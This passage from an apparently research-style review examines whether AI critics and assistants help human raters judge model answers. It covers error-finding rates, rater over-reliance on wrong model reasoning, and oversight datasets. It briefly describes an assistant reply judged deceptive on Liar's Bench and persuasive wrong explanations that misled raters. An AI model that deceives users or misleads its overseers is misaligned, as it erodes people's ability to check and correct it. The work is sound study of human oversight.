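Critics' ability to find errors does not seem limited to code and other formal subjects, since their scores were not clearly lower in law and medicine. The best model named the error in about four out of five flawed answers in law, medicine and surgery, and did worst in science, where specialists had worked to hide the errors. But the differences between subjects are hard to interpret because they depend so much on how the researchers made each dataset. For example, a planted error in a short calculation is easier to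 identify than one that a physicist has rewritten to deceive people.

Human scores in law suggest that experts agree more easily on whether a sentence is flawed than on what the flaw is. The human legal expert judged whether sentences were flawed about as well as the best model, but described the same flaw as the other experts only 59% of the time. One lawyer may think that a sentence misstates a rule, while another thinks that it states the right rule but applies it wrongly. Raters would have the same trouble with a critic, whose objection might be true but different from their own.

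### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

The two tasks have different measures, so the first table can't show how often a model calls an answer flawed and then names the wrong error. An earlier version of *FindTheFlaws* gives more detail on an older group of models, and it allows a direct comparison. These are the figures for o3-mini, a model from January 2025:

| Subject | Flawed solutions it called flawed | Flawed solutions whose error it named | Sound solutions it called flawed |
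|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Science | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| Arguments about code | 87% | 60% | 4% |

In every subject, the model called more answers flawed than it could explain, as models did with summaries in 2022. In science, over a third of its correct rejections missed the error that the experts had identified. The last column, which shows how often the model rejected sound solutions, is at least as important for raters, and OpenAI's main experiments with code had no equivalent measure. The model rejected almost half of the sound science solutions. Other models made the same mistake, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62% of them.

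These figures allow a rough estimate of what a rater could gain by checking objections. On 100 flawed and 100 sound science solutions, a rater who copies o3-mini's verdicts rejects 96 of the flawed ones and accepts 55 of the sound ones, so she is right about 76% of the time. If she instead checks every objection perfectly and rejects a solution only when the critic has named the real error, she rejects 62 of the flawed solutions and accepts all the sound ones, so she is right 81% of the time. In medicine, copying is more accurate than checking (89% against 83%) because the critic never rejected a sound answer and gave the wrong reason for some of its correct rejections. In mathematics, the two methods are almost equally accurate. Requiring a confirmed objection therefore helps when the critic raises many false alarms, but lowers accuracy when its verdicts are better than its explanations.

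The estimate is probably too harsh on the critic. For mathematics and science, the researchers counted only the first error in a solution, so a model that pointed to a real but later error got no credit, although a rater could still use that objection. Even when the researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, it matched the experts on the first error in only 79% of the science cases and 91% of the mathematics cases, which suggests that some disagreement is about how to describe an error. But no real rater checks perfectly, and one who lacks the knowledge to dismiss the objection about 4 and 6 would do worse than calculated here.

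Errors that leave the conclusion intact are much harder to find. In one version of the code task, the researchers kept only arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for faulty reasons, like the proof that ends with "6 divides n". The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and people 26%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these cases are ambiguous, since the human experts agreed so little. They also read through typical failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with a correct conclusion. Developers who want to reward sound reasoning as well as right answers need raters to catch these errors, which critics were worst at finding in these tests.

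Medicine has the most room for improvement. A single clinician accepted 56% of the flawed medical answers as correct, while o3-mini accepted 22%, even though the clinicians who worked on the dataset could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Part of the reason is that the clinicians read GPT-4's long arguments for its conclusions while forming their own. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did rather poorly on this kind of question. The main clinician then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians didn't change significantly.

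## Why finding more flaws may not improve the verdict

A critic can find the real error and still leave the rater no better at judging answers. On Recchia and colleagues' science questions, o3-mini identified most of the errors but also rejected almost half of the correct solutions. A rater who accepts every objection from such a critic marks down more good answers as well as more bad ones, so her verdicts may be no more accurate than before.

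### The arithmetic of one verdict

Suppose that every answer is either sound or flawed and the rater has to say which. How much a critic helps her then depends on six probabilities. All the values here are invented:

| Symbol | Probability that | Checkable task | Vague task |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | the rater finds the flaw in a flawed answer by herself | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | the critic names that flaw | 0.7 | 0.7 |
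| a | the rater accepts the true objection | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| f | the rater wrongly rejects a sound answer by herself | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| g | the critic raises a false objection to a sound answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b | the rater accepts the false objection | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A rater judging a summary with its source at hand can look up most objections. Judging an essay is a vaguer task because nothing on the page settles whether an objection is right, so the rater rejects more of the true objections and accepts more of the false ones.

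A flawed answer gets past her only if she misses the flaw herself and the critic doesn't lead her to it. She wrongly rejects a sound answer if she makes the mistake unprompted, or if she would have accepted the answer but believes a false objection. If these events are independent, the share of flawed answers she catches (D) and the share of sound answers she rejects (F) are

D = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − c·a)

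F = f + (1 − f)·g·b

When half the answers are flawed, her accuracy is the average of D and 1 − F. For the checkable task, D is 1 − 0.7 × 0.37 and F is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08. For the vague task, D is 1 − 0.7 × 0.58 and F is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3.

| | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| With critic, checkable task | 74% | 17% | 78% |
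| With critic, vague task | 59% | 37% | 61% |

On the vague task, the rater catches almost twice as many flawed answers as she did alone, and her accuracy rises by one point.

In the vague task, accuracy would reach only 67.5% if the critic named every flaw (c = 1) but raised as many false objections as before. With the original critic, accuracy would reach 69% if the rater dismissed false objections as reliably as in the checkable task (b = 0.2).

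The result also depends on how many answers are flawed. If only one in five is flawed, a rater working alone is right 78% of the time, because she accepts most answers and most are sound. The critic raises this to 81% on the checkable task and lowers it to 62% on the vague one. As models improve, raters see fewer flawed answers, so false objections matter more.

The formulas leave out nitpicks, which do the same harm as false objections if they lead the rater to reject a sound answer. They also leave out two more serious possibilities: the rater and the critic may overlook the same flaws, and a list of objections may change how closely the rater reads. If the list halved her own detection rate to 0.15, her accuracy on the vague task would be 57%, lower than without help.

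It is unclear how often that happens. Zouhar and colleagues report that translators marked no errors in most of the segments where the AI system had marked none. They took this as a sign that the system misses little, but the translators may instead have checked unmarked segments less carefully. Their test with damaged translations is evidence against that explanation, because the AI's help didn't make translators miss more errors.

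### Evidence without the AI's conclusion

The best evidence on how raters respond to correct and incorrect help comes from a study of factual prose. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers with no special skill in fact-checking to judge whether single sentences were accurate, and measured the accuracy of their verdicts. The help was a fact-checking assistant's output rather than a critique.

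The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims and searched the web. It then picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of samples that agreed with this verdict.

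The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters without help on 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, which are the ones a developer would most want a person to judge. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%.

Nine groups of raters each saw a different version of the assistant's output, and a tenth worked without it. The assisted groups read several warnings that the output could be misleading. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences, for the versions whose exact accuracy the researchers report:

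| What raters saw | Accuracy | Effect where the assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Significantly worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, which would make every gain two points smaller.)

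Only the version with search results and quotations did significantly better than no help. Accuracy was lower when the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were added, but not significantly. The other versions, which combined reasoning, verdicts and confidence in different ways, scored slightly but not significantly above no help.

The averages combine larger effects in opposite directions. Raters working alone were right on 61.4% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong. The researchers' statistical model implies that seeing the reasoning and verdicts more than halved their odds of being right on these sentences, which would lower their accuracy to roughly 42%. To average 69.8% overall, they must have been right on about 88% of the sentences that the assistant got right, up from about 71% alone. The 42%, 88% and 71% figures are estimates from the published results.

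Raters also did significantly worse when the assistant was wrong and they saw its verdict with only a confidence score. A verdict shown alone had no significant effect. The opposing arguments avoided over-reliance, but raters then relied too little on the assistant when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that the length of the text may have put raters off. They also had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides.

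Offering raters double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct didn't solve the problem. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

In a later round, many raters had practised on similar tasks, and those without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A developer who keeps the same raters for months should expect help that only makes up for a lack of skill to become less useful as the raters gain that skill.

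A critique resembles the versions that misled people more than the one that helped, because it claims that a sentence is wrong and argues for that conclusion. A critic that quotes its source would at least give the rater something to check. But the raters who did best saw no claim that anything was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a quotation can offset a false objection.

An older experiment suggests that quotations alone aren't enough. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 online workers judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive, half of which were true. Some workers saw passages from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, and some saw both. Another group saw one explanation for each side. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, reached the right conclusion on 78% of the claims.

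| What workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than chance. Many said it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. Workers who overruled a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation described a claim about where a man had died as false but included details that confirmed it.

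These figures give rough values for a and b. Correct explanations cut workers' errors from 39% to 13%, which means they corrected about two thirds of the workers who would have been wrong without help (a = 0.67). Wrong explanations cut accuracy from 49% to 35%, which means they misled about 29% of those who would have been right (b = 0.29). With these values and the rest unchanged, accuracy on the checkable task above is 71%, still well above the 60% of a rater working alone.

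But an explanation that supports a claim works differently from an objection. Some of the wrong explanations rejected true claims, as a false objection does. Others endorsed false claims, which is more like a critic finding no flaws in a bad answer. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both report the two kinds together, so neither study measures b on its own.

### Whether a critique is easier to judge than an answer

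If judging an objection is easier than judging the answer, a should be high and b low. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a stronger version of this idea, that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the answer, and that this continues at every further level. (This is a different Wen from the one who led the 2024 study of how RLHF teaches models to mislead people.)

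The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, compared them in writing and chose an answer of their own. The researchers call the result a critique. Others did the same with two critiques. Everyone who judged other people's work therefore also answered the question, and the critiques here are comparisons rather than lists of objections.

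A critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of majority votes among five answers or three critiques, which take about as much effort.

| Subject | Answering | Critiquing two answers | Critiquing two critiques | Better of the two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
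| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every subject. But in four of the five, a critique of critiques beat the better vote by no more than one question out of 64 (1.6 points). The largest lead, in mathematics, was four points, or about two and a half questions, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the structure itself helps, but on these figures, most of the gain could come from having more people work on the question.

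People also spent less time on critiques of critiques than on answers in every subject except mathematics. In Chinese reading the average fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3, while in mathematics it rose from 14.6 to 15.5. A proof or calculation may take just as long to check after someone else has commented on it.

In a second experiment, the same people judged the work of two versions of the Qwen2.5 model on questions that were harder for the people than for the models. This experiment is closer to critique assistance, because some people saw two AI answers and others saw the same kind of answers with two AI critiques.

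| Questions and model | No AI output | Two AI answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the answers improved accuracy most, as expected when the model knows more than the rater. Adding the critiques raised accuracy in three rows and lowered it in one. If each figure is based on 64 questions, as in the first experiment, the critiques added six correct verdicts out of 256 overall, or a little over two percentage points. The next level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. Wen and colleagues emphasise that people usually beat the model's accuracy at the previous level. This happened in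 ten of the twelve comparisons, though often by only a few questions.

The models date from 2024, and better critics might help more. But every question had one correct option, so the experiment did not test subjects where the answer is in dispute.

### Which numbers researchers have measured

Outside code, researchers have measured some of the six probabilities directly and others only in combination:

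| Symbol | Closest measurement outside code |
|---|---|
| h | Raters found 27% of planted flaws in summaries; a single clinician rejected 44% of flawed medical answers |
| c | The best models named 69% to 87% of the errors in Recchia and colleagues' datasets, depending on the subject |
| a | Translation raters kept 47.5% to 83.4% of earlier error marks, depending on the setting |
| f | No separate figure in any of these studies |
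| g | o3-mini rejected 0% of sound answers in medicine, 23% in mathematics and 45% in science |
| b | Translation raters kept a median of 8.8% or 13.5% of false error marks, depending on the languages |

The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues gives only the product of c and a. Raters found 27% of planted flaws without the critic and 45% with it, so the formula for D puts c·a at about 0.25. The critic may have named few of the flaws, or raters may have dismissed many true objections. We can't calculate b from the share of listed objections that were valid, which barely changed with help, because it leaves out the false objections that raters saw and rejected. Similarly, assisted raters of code let through more false objections than people make unaided, but that count doesn't give the share of false objections they accepted.

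*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of b. Translation raters revised error marks that were already on a text, and the researchers had added artificial marks to passages where no earlier human rater had found an error. The researchers expected raters to keep almost none of the artificial marks, but the medians in the table are higher. Some raters kept far more, including one working from English into German who kept 78.8%. These outliers raised the overall share of artificial marks kept to 12.8% in one language pair and 24.8% in the other.

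Even the higher figure is well below the b of 0.5 in the vague task. But a highlighted phrase, unlike an objection, comes with no argument, and these raters knew both languages and had the source text in front of them. An accountant who reads a fluent but false objection to medical advice has neither the relevant expertise nor a source text to check it against. None of these studies measured a or b for essays or advice, so the values for the vague task remain guesses.

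A fairly simple experiment could measure both. Researchers would mix sound and flawed answers, attach true objections to some and false ones to others, and record which objections each rater accepts and the final verdict. They would also need a group without objections to measure h and f. For essays, the hard part would be deciding which objections are false.

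## Whether verdicts on factual and open-ended answers improve

Two groups of researchers have given people help from a model (arguments, research questions, candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks) and scored their final verdicts against reference answers. On average, people with help were about as accurate as the model alone, and often slightly less accurate. Unlike OpenAI with CriticGPT, neither group showed people a critic's objections, but people did read a model's reasons for accepting or doubting an answer.

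### Accuracy when the model is wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, split people's accuracy according to whether a model had answered the same question correctly. Suppose the model is right on a share m of the questions. If people's accuracy is q₁ on those questions and q₀ on the rest, then

people's accuracy = m × q₁ + (1 − m) × q₀

Here q₀ is the chance that people are right given that the model is wrong. Someone who always copies the model has a q₁ of 1 and a q₀ of 0, so her accuracy is m. To beat copying, she has to correct more of the model's errors than she adds by overruling its right answers:

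(1 − m) × q₀ > m × (1 − q₁)

If the model is right 75% of the time and a rater overrules one in ten of its right answers, she must catch more than 30% of its errors (q₀ > 30%) to be more accurate than the model. If the model is right 95% of the time and she overrules right answers at the same rate, she will be less accurate than the model even if she catches every error.

For a developer, q₀ also measures how much the human ratings add, because a rater who agrees with the model when it is wrong tells the developer nothing new. Over-reliance lowers q₀ while raising q₁, so it may not show up in the average.

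### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that few people could answer from memory. In the first, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three correctly, and told participants that the model was right most of the time.

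Each participant first said how likely each option was. Half then read two model-written arguments, one for each option. Everyone questioned the model freely and gave new probabilities, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers also taught them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
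| People before talking with the model | 55% |
| People who talked with the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then talked with the model | 73% |
| Model, asked directly | 75% |

Talking with the model made people much more accurate, but the assisted participants together scored 71%, significantly below the model. Among them, only the group that hadn't read the arguments was significantly less accurate than the model, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

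Help clearly worked only on the questions that the model got wrong, where people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They report no matching loss of accuracy on the questions that the model got right. If there was none, the four-point lead in the table came entirely from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, which would mean a lead of about 16 points on those.

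This result is mildly encouraging for critique assistance. One of the two arguments always opposed the model's own answer, as a critic would. That argument defended the wrong option on three questions out of four, like a false objection, and the right option on the rest, like a true one. People seem to have gained from the true objections without being harmed much by the false ones. But this model had to argue for both sides every time, whereas a critic can report no errors when it finds none.

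Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, for a total of 192 cases across both groups. People answered 72 of them correctly, so q₀ was 37.5%. With an overall accuracy of 71%, q₁ must have been about 82%. Compared with copying the model's answers, people therefore gained about 9 percentage points by correcting its errors and lost about 13 by overruling its right answers.

Even a q₀ of 37.5% overstates how well people caught errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer, although it had got the question wrong when the researchers prepared the experiment. In 12 others, people had pressed the wrong button, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the 192, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told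 them. A model that is wrong but consistent would give people fewer contradictions to catch.

The arguments also made people more cautious. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically end at about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Because the model was right on most questions, this caution made people's probabilities less accurate overall, though they were no less accurate in choosing an answer.

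Recchia and colleagues also told half the participants about a £6 bonus they could earn if their conversations taught GPT-3.5 a way of questioning that raised its own accuracy by ten points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus made no difference to accuracy, and nobody earned it. One participant came close by holding long conversations that prompted the model to reconsider. The researchers think this worked mainly by giving the model more steps to correct itself, so it may not help much in learning how to check a model's claims.

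### Research questions for checking a long answer

In the first experiment, people couldn't look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well in a small trial of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, the freelancers read a long answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

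Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same model wrote to help them check its answer. In one example, they had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The model's first two suggestions, both marked high priority, were to look up what each word meant. Like a critique, the list pointed to where an error might be, but it contained no claim that there was one.

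| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer and research questions, then web research | 73% |
| Answer only, then web research | 74% |
| No AI, web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Model | 75% |

The research questions given as guidance did not help. The first 67 people to finish did significantly worse with them than without them (72% against 74%). The remaining 39 were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer and had clearer permission to take longer, and the guidance made no significant difference to their results. It also made no significant difference on the questions the model got wrong.

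After looking things up, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, a wrong legal answer may quote three rules correctly but misapply the last one, so someone who looks up the rules will find support for most of the answer.

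Poor research questions may explain part of the failure. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions, and about half of those marked high priority, would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Every list for a wrong answer had at least one question the experts found useful, but people may have spent their 20 minutes on the others. If so, a list of only the useful questions would have been a fairer test, just as a perfect list of planted bugs showed what a strong code reviewer might do for developers.

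Scores varied far more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the rest. Two of the ten got 90% and 88% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had read the model's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, below nearly everyone in the main experiment. The comparison is weak because the group was small and recruited separately. But the results fit the idea that reading the model's answer first pulls people's accuracy towards the model's, which helps people who are poor at research and holds back those who are good at it.

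Recchia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best researchers had worked, but the fine-tuned model did no better than asking GPT-4o directly. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten people who only read a modern leading model's preferred answer and its reasons.

### Committees of raters on eight kinds of question

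GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and every question in those experiments had two options, one of them right. Shi and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of questions, chosen because they resemble the work of overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three raters judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each kind of help. The most common verdict in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

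One kind of help, Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from taking its top answer. The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini 3 Flash to divide the question into smaller ones. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest to the raters.

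| Committee | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

(The third column follows from the other published figures.)

Overall accuracy barely moved, but q₀ fell from about 37% to about 21% with either kind of help. Raters gained about as much on the items the model got right as they lost on the items it got wrong.

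Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items, more than the committees that read its candidates. Gemini alone was right on about 63.4%, and committees with its subtasks beat it by about a point. They gained by overruling fewer of Gemini's right answers than committees without help did, though they also corrected fewer of its mistakes. On the items that the researchers held back for testing, their lead over Gemini was 1.6 points and statistically significant, but Sonnet alone was slightly more accurate than these committees.

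Help also reduced what a developer could gain by combining committees with Sonnet. On 12.7% of all items, committees without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached 78.0% accuracy. With Sonnet's candidates, committees corrected it on only about 7% of items, which lowers that maximum to about 72%.

In practice, nobody knows whether to believe the human or the model verdict on a given item. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly by comparing how confident the human and the model were. Across 260 combinations, even the rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

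### Why help gained 30 points on one dataset and lost 26 on another

The small changes in the average combine large changes on individual datasets. These are committee accuracies on the test items:

| Dataset | What raters judged | No help | Candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | When to treat groups of people differently, by law or medicine | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
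| FACTS | Factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an assistant's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
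| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Attune | Which of two replies a person preferred | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on Diff-Aware, the bias dataset. Raters had little idea of the answers, and the models got many of them right. Deferring to the models helps in this situation, and copying their answers would have been at least as accurate as the assisted raters were. The dataset has only 120 items, 58 of them in the test set, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

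On FACTS, Sonnet's candidates lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points over all 300 questions. The assistants had no web search, although Sonnet and Gemini did when tested alone. Raters without help did very well, probably because many searched. Raters who might otherwise have looked up the answer seem to have picked one of the three plausible names they were shown.

Gemini's subtasks did less damage on FACTS, but one question shows how they could mislead raters. Raters had to find a Danish film director from clues about the birth years of two other people. Gemini's own final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three subtasks started from a different name that the model had filled in, and each led to a different wrong director.

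Human raters contributed most on unsafe requests. On SafeAgent's detailed unsafe plans, committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. With help, raters approved more plans of both kinds, so their accuracy rose on safe plans and fell on unsafe ones. The combined figures in the table don't show this shift.

The closest case to a critic's true objection failing to persuade is a conversation from Liar's Bench. A user asked which statistic about eating disorders applied to "my demographic", and the assistant chose the one for men. When asked about the user's gender, it then said it had no information. The reference verdict is that this reply was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included this verdict and the reason for it, but Sonnet preferred one that defended the reply as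 truthful. Two of the three assisted raters chose that one.

When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate on Liar's Bench picked the right one. Raters couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so they weren't following Sonnet's ranking. They may have found the reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, though people tend to do badly on these questions anyway.

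With subtasks, people mostly reviewed the model's work. On CulturalBench, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the rater to answer. A rater can spend time going through five filled-in steps without forming her own view of the question. Across the datasets, large increases in the time people spent did not consistently come with better accuracy.

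### Conversation and values

Attune is the dataset closest to the advice and open-ended conversation that critics would have to handle. Raters saw two replies from an AI assistant and judged which one the person in the original conversation had preferred. On the 412 test items, committees scored 46.1% without help, 50.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 44.7% with Gemini's subtasks. Sonnet alone scored 53.4%. None of these scores was clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

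One reason may be that the raters didn't see the earlier conversation, which the original user had in mind. In one item, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and so did the three raters without help. All three raters who read Sonnet's critique, that the question about a film seemed out of place without prior context, chose the other reply. So did the three who used Gemini's subtasks, where Gemini had already filled in "yes" for whether the reply mentioning the film contained an irrelevant reference.

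Sonnet's remark is effectively an objection, and it changed people's verdicts. The objection may have been false, depending on what the missing conversation contained. If the user had mentioned a film earlier, the question was a good one, and a rater who could read the whole exchange might have dismissed the objection immediately.

In another item, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had harmed the art. The raters working alone, like the user, preferred the reply that took up the user's specific point. Gemini's subtasks had raters judge which reply gave a "more empathetic and detailed validation" but already named the other reply as the answer. All three assisted raters chose that reply. They took one to six minutes, compared with 30 to 80 seconds for those working alone, and spent much of the extra time on steps that restated the model's preference.

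The unaided committee did better than Sonnet when the two replies were almost identical. Where the two disagreed on such pairs, the committee matched the user's preference 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. Where they disagreed on other pairs, Sonnet matched it 75 times and the committee 28 times. Human judgement may be most useful for small differences of tone, but these results are measured against user preferences that nobody could predict well.

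Reference answers can also mislead on factual questions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind open-ended answers that a dataset had marked right or wrong by comparing them with a reference list. About 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct, while about 4% of those marked right were wrong. A rater who judged 100 of the rejected answers perfectly would therefore score only about 70% against the list, so help that improved her fact-checking could lower her score.

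Recchia and colleagues avoided this by using two fixed options and having experts or a grammar-checking program confirm which was right. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, but they still found doubtful labels. In one SHADE-Arena item, assisted raters appeared to have wrongly followed a model's verdict that an agent was suspicious, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had done what the model described.

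### Different raters in each condition

Shi and colleagues' comparison between help and no help is observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On Diff-Aware, only 13 people made all the unassisted judgements. If those 13 knew less than the 21 and 32 people in the assisted groups, part of the 30-point gain comes from who took part. The researchers also used a different model for each kind of help, so their data can't separate the effect of the subtasks from the effect of Gemini.

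The researchers found two mistakes in their own data that would have changed their conclusions. In an early version, some questions had about seven judgements without help and about three with help. Combining more judgements gives a more accurate verdict, so working without help looked better than it was. On CulturalBench, their software discarded 25.8% of the judgements made without help because people formatted them differently, but almost none of those made with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on this dataset. They corrected both mistakes, but differences of two or three points between conditions deserve little weight.

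The fall in q₀ is harder to dismiss. It was about 15 points with each kind of help, and Jain and colleagues' experiments on a single task showed the same pattern when raters saw a model's reasoning and verdicts. But q₀ depends on whether Sonnet or Gemini got the question right when tested alone, and raters did not always see that same answer. On FACTS, a rater could follow wrong candidate answers from an assistant without search on a question that the same model got right with search.

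Shi and colleagues suggest two changes to the assistance. The first is to show people evidence without the model's verdict, which worked best in Jain and colleagues' study. Critiques can't fully do this, because an objection already implies a judgement of the answer. The second is to ask people for their own verdict before showing them any advice. Raters could do this by scoring an answer, reading the objections and then deciding whether to change the score. That may not be enough, because participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave their own probabilities first and still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

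### Trials of critiques on open-ended answers

A limited search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 that showed raters a critic's objections to open-ended answers and scored the raters' verdicts. The closest match is *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI judge for teaching videos. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, rated 12 videos on ten scales. They first rated every video without help, then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating and could revise their own. They were told "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy".

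The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores without telling the experts, and the altered scores looked like the rest. This lets them measure how often people accept bad advice after committing to a verdict. But the AI's advice was still a verdict, even though it came with reasons. Every expert also saw the AI's scores in the second round, and no group rated the videos twice without them, so any improvement could come from taking a second look.

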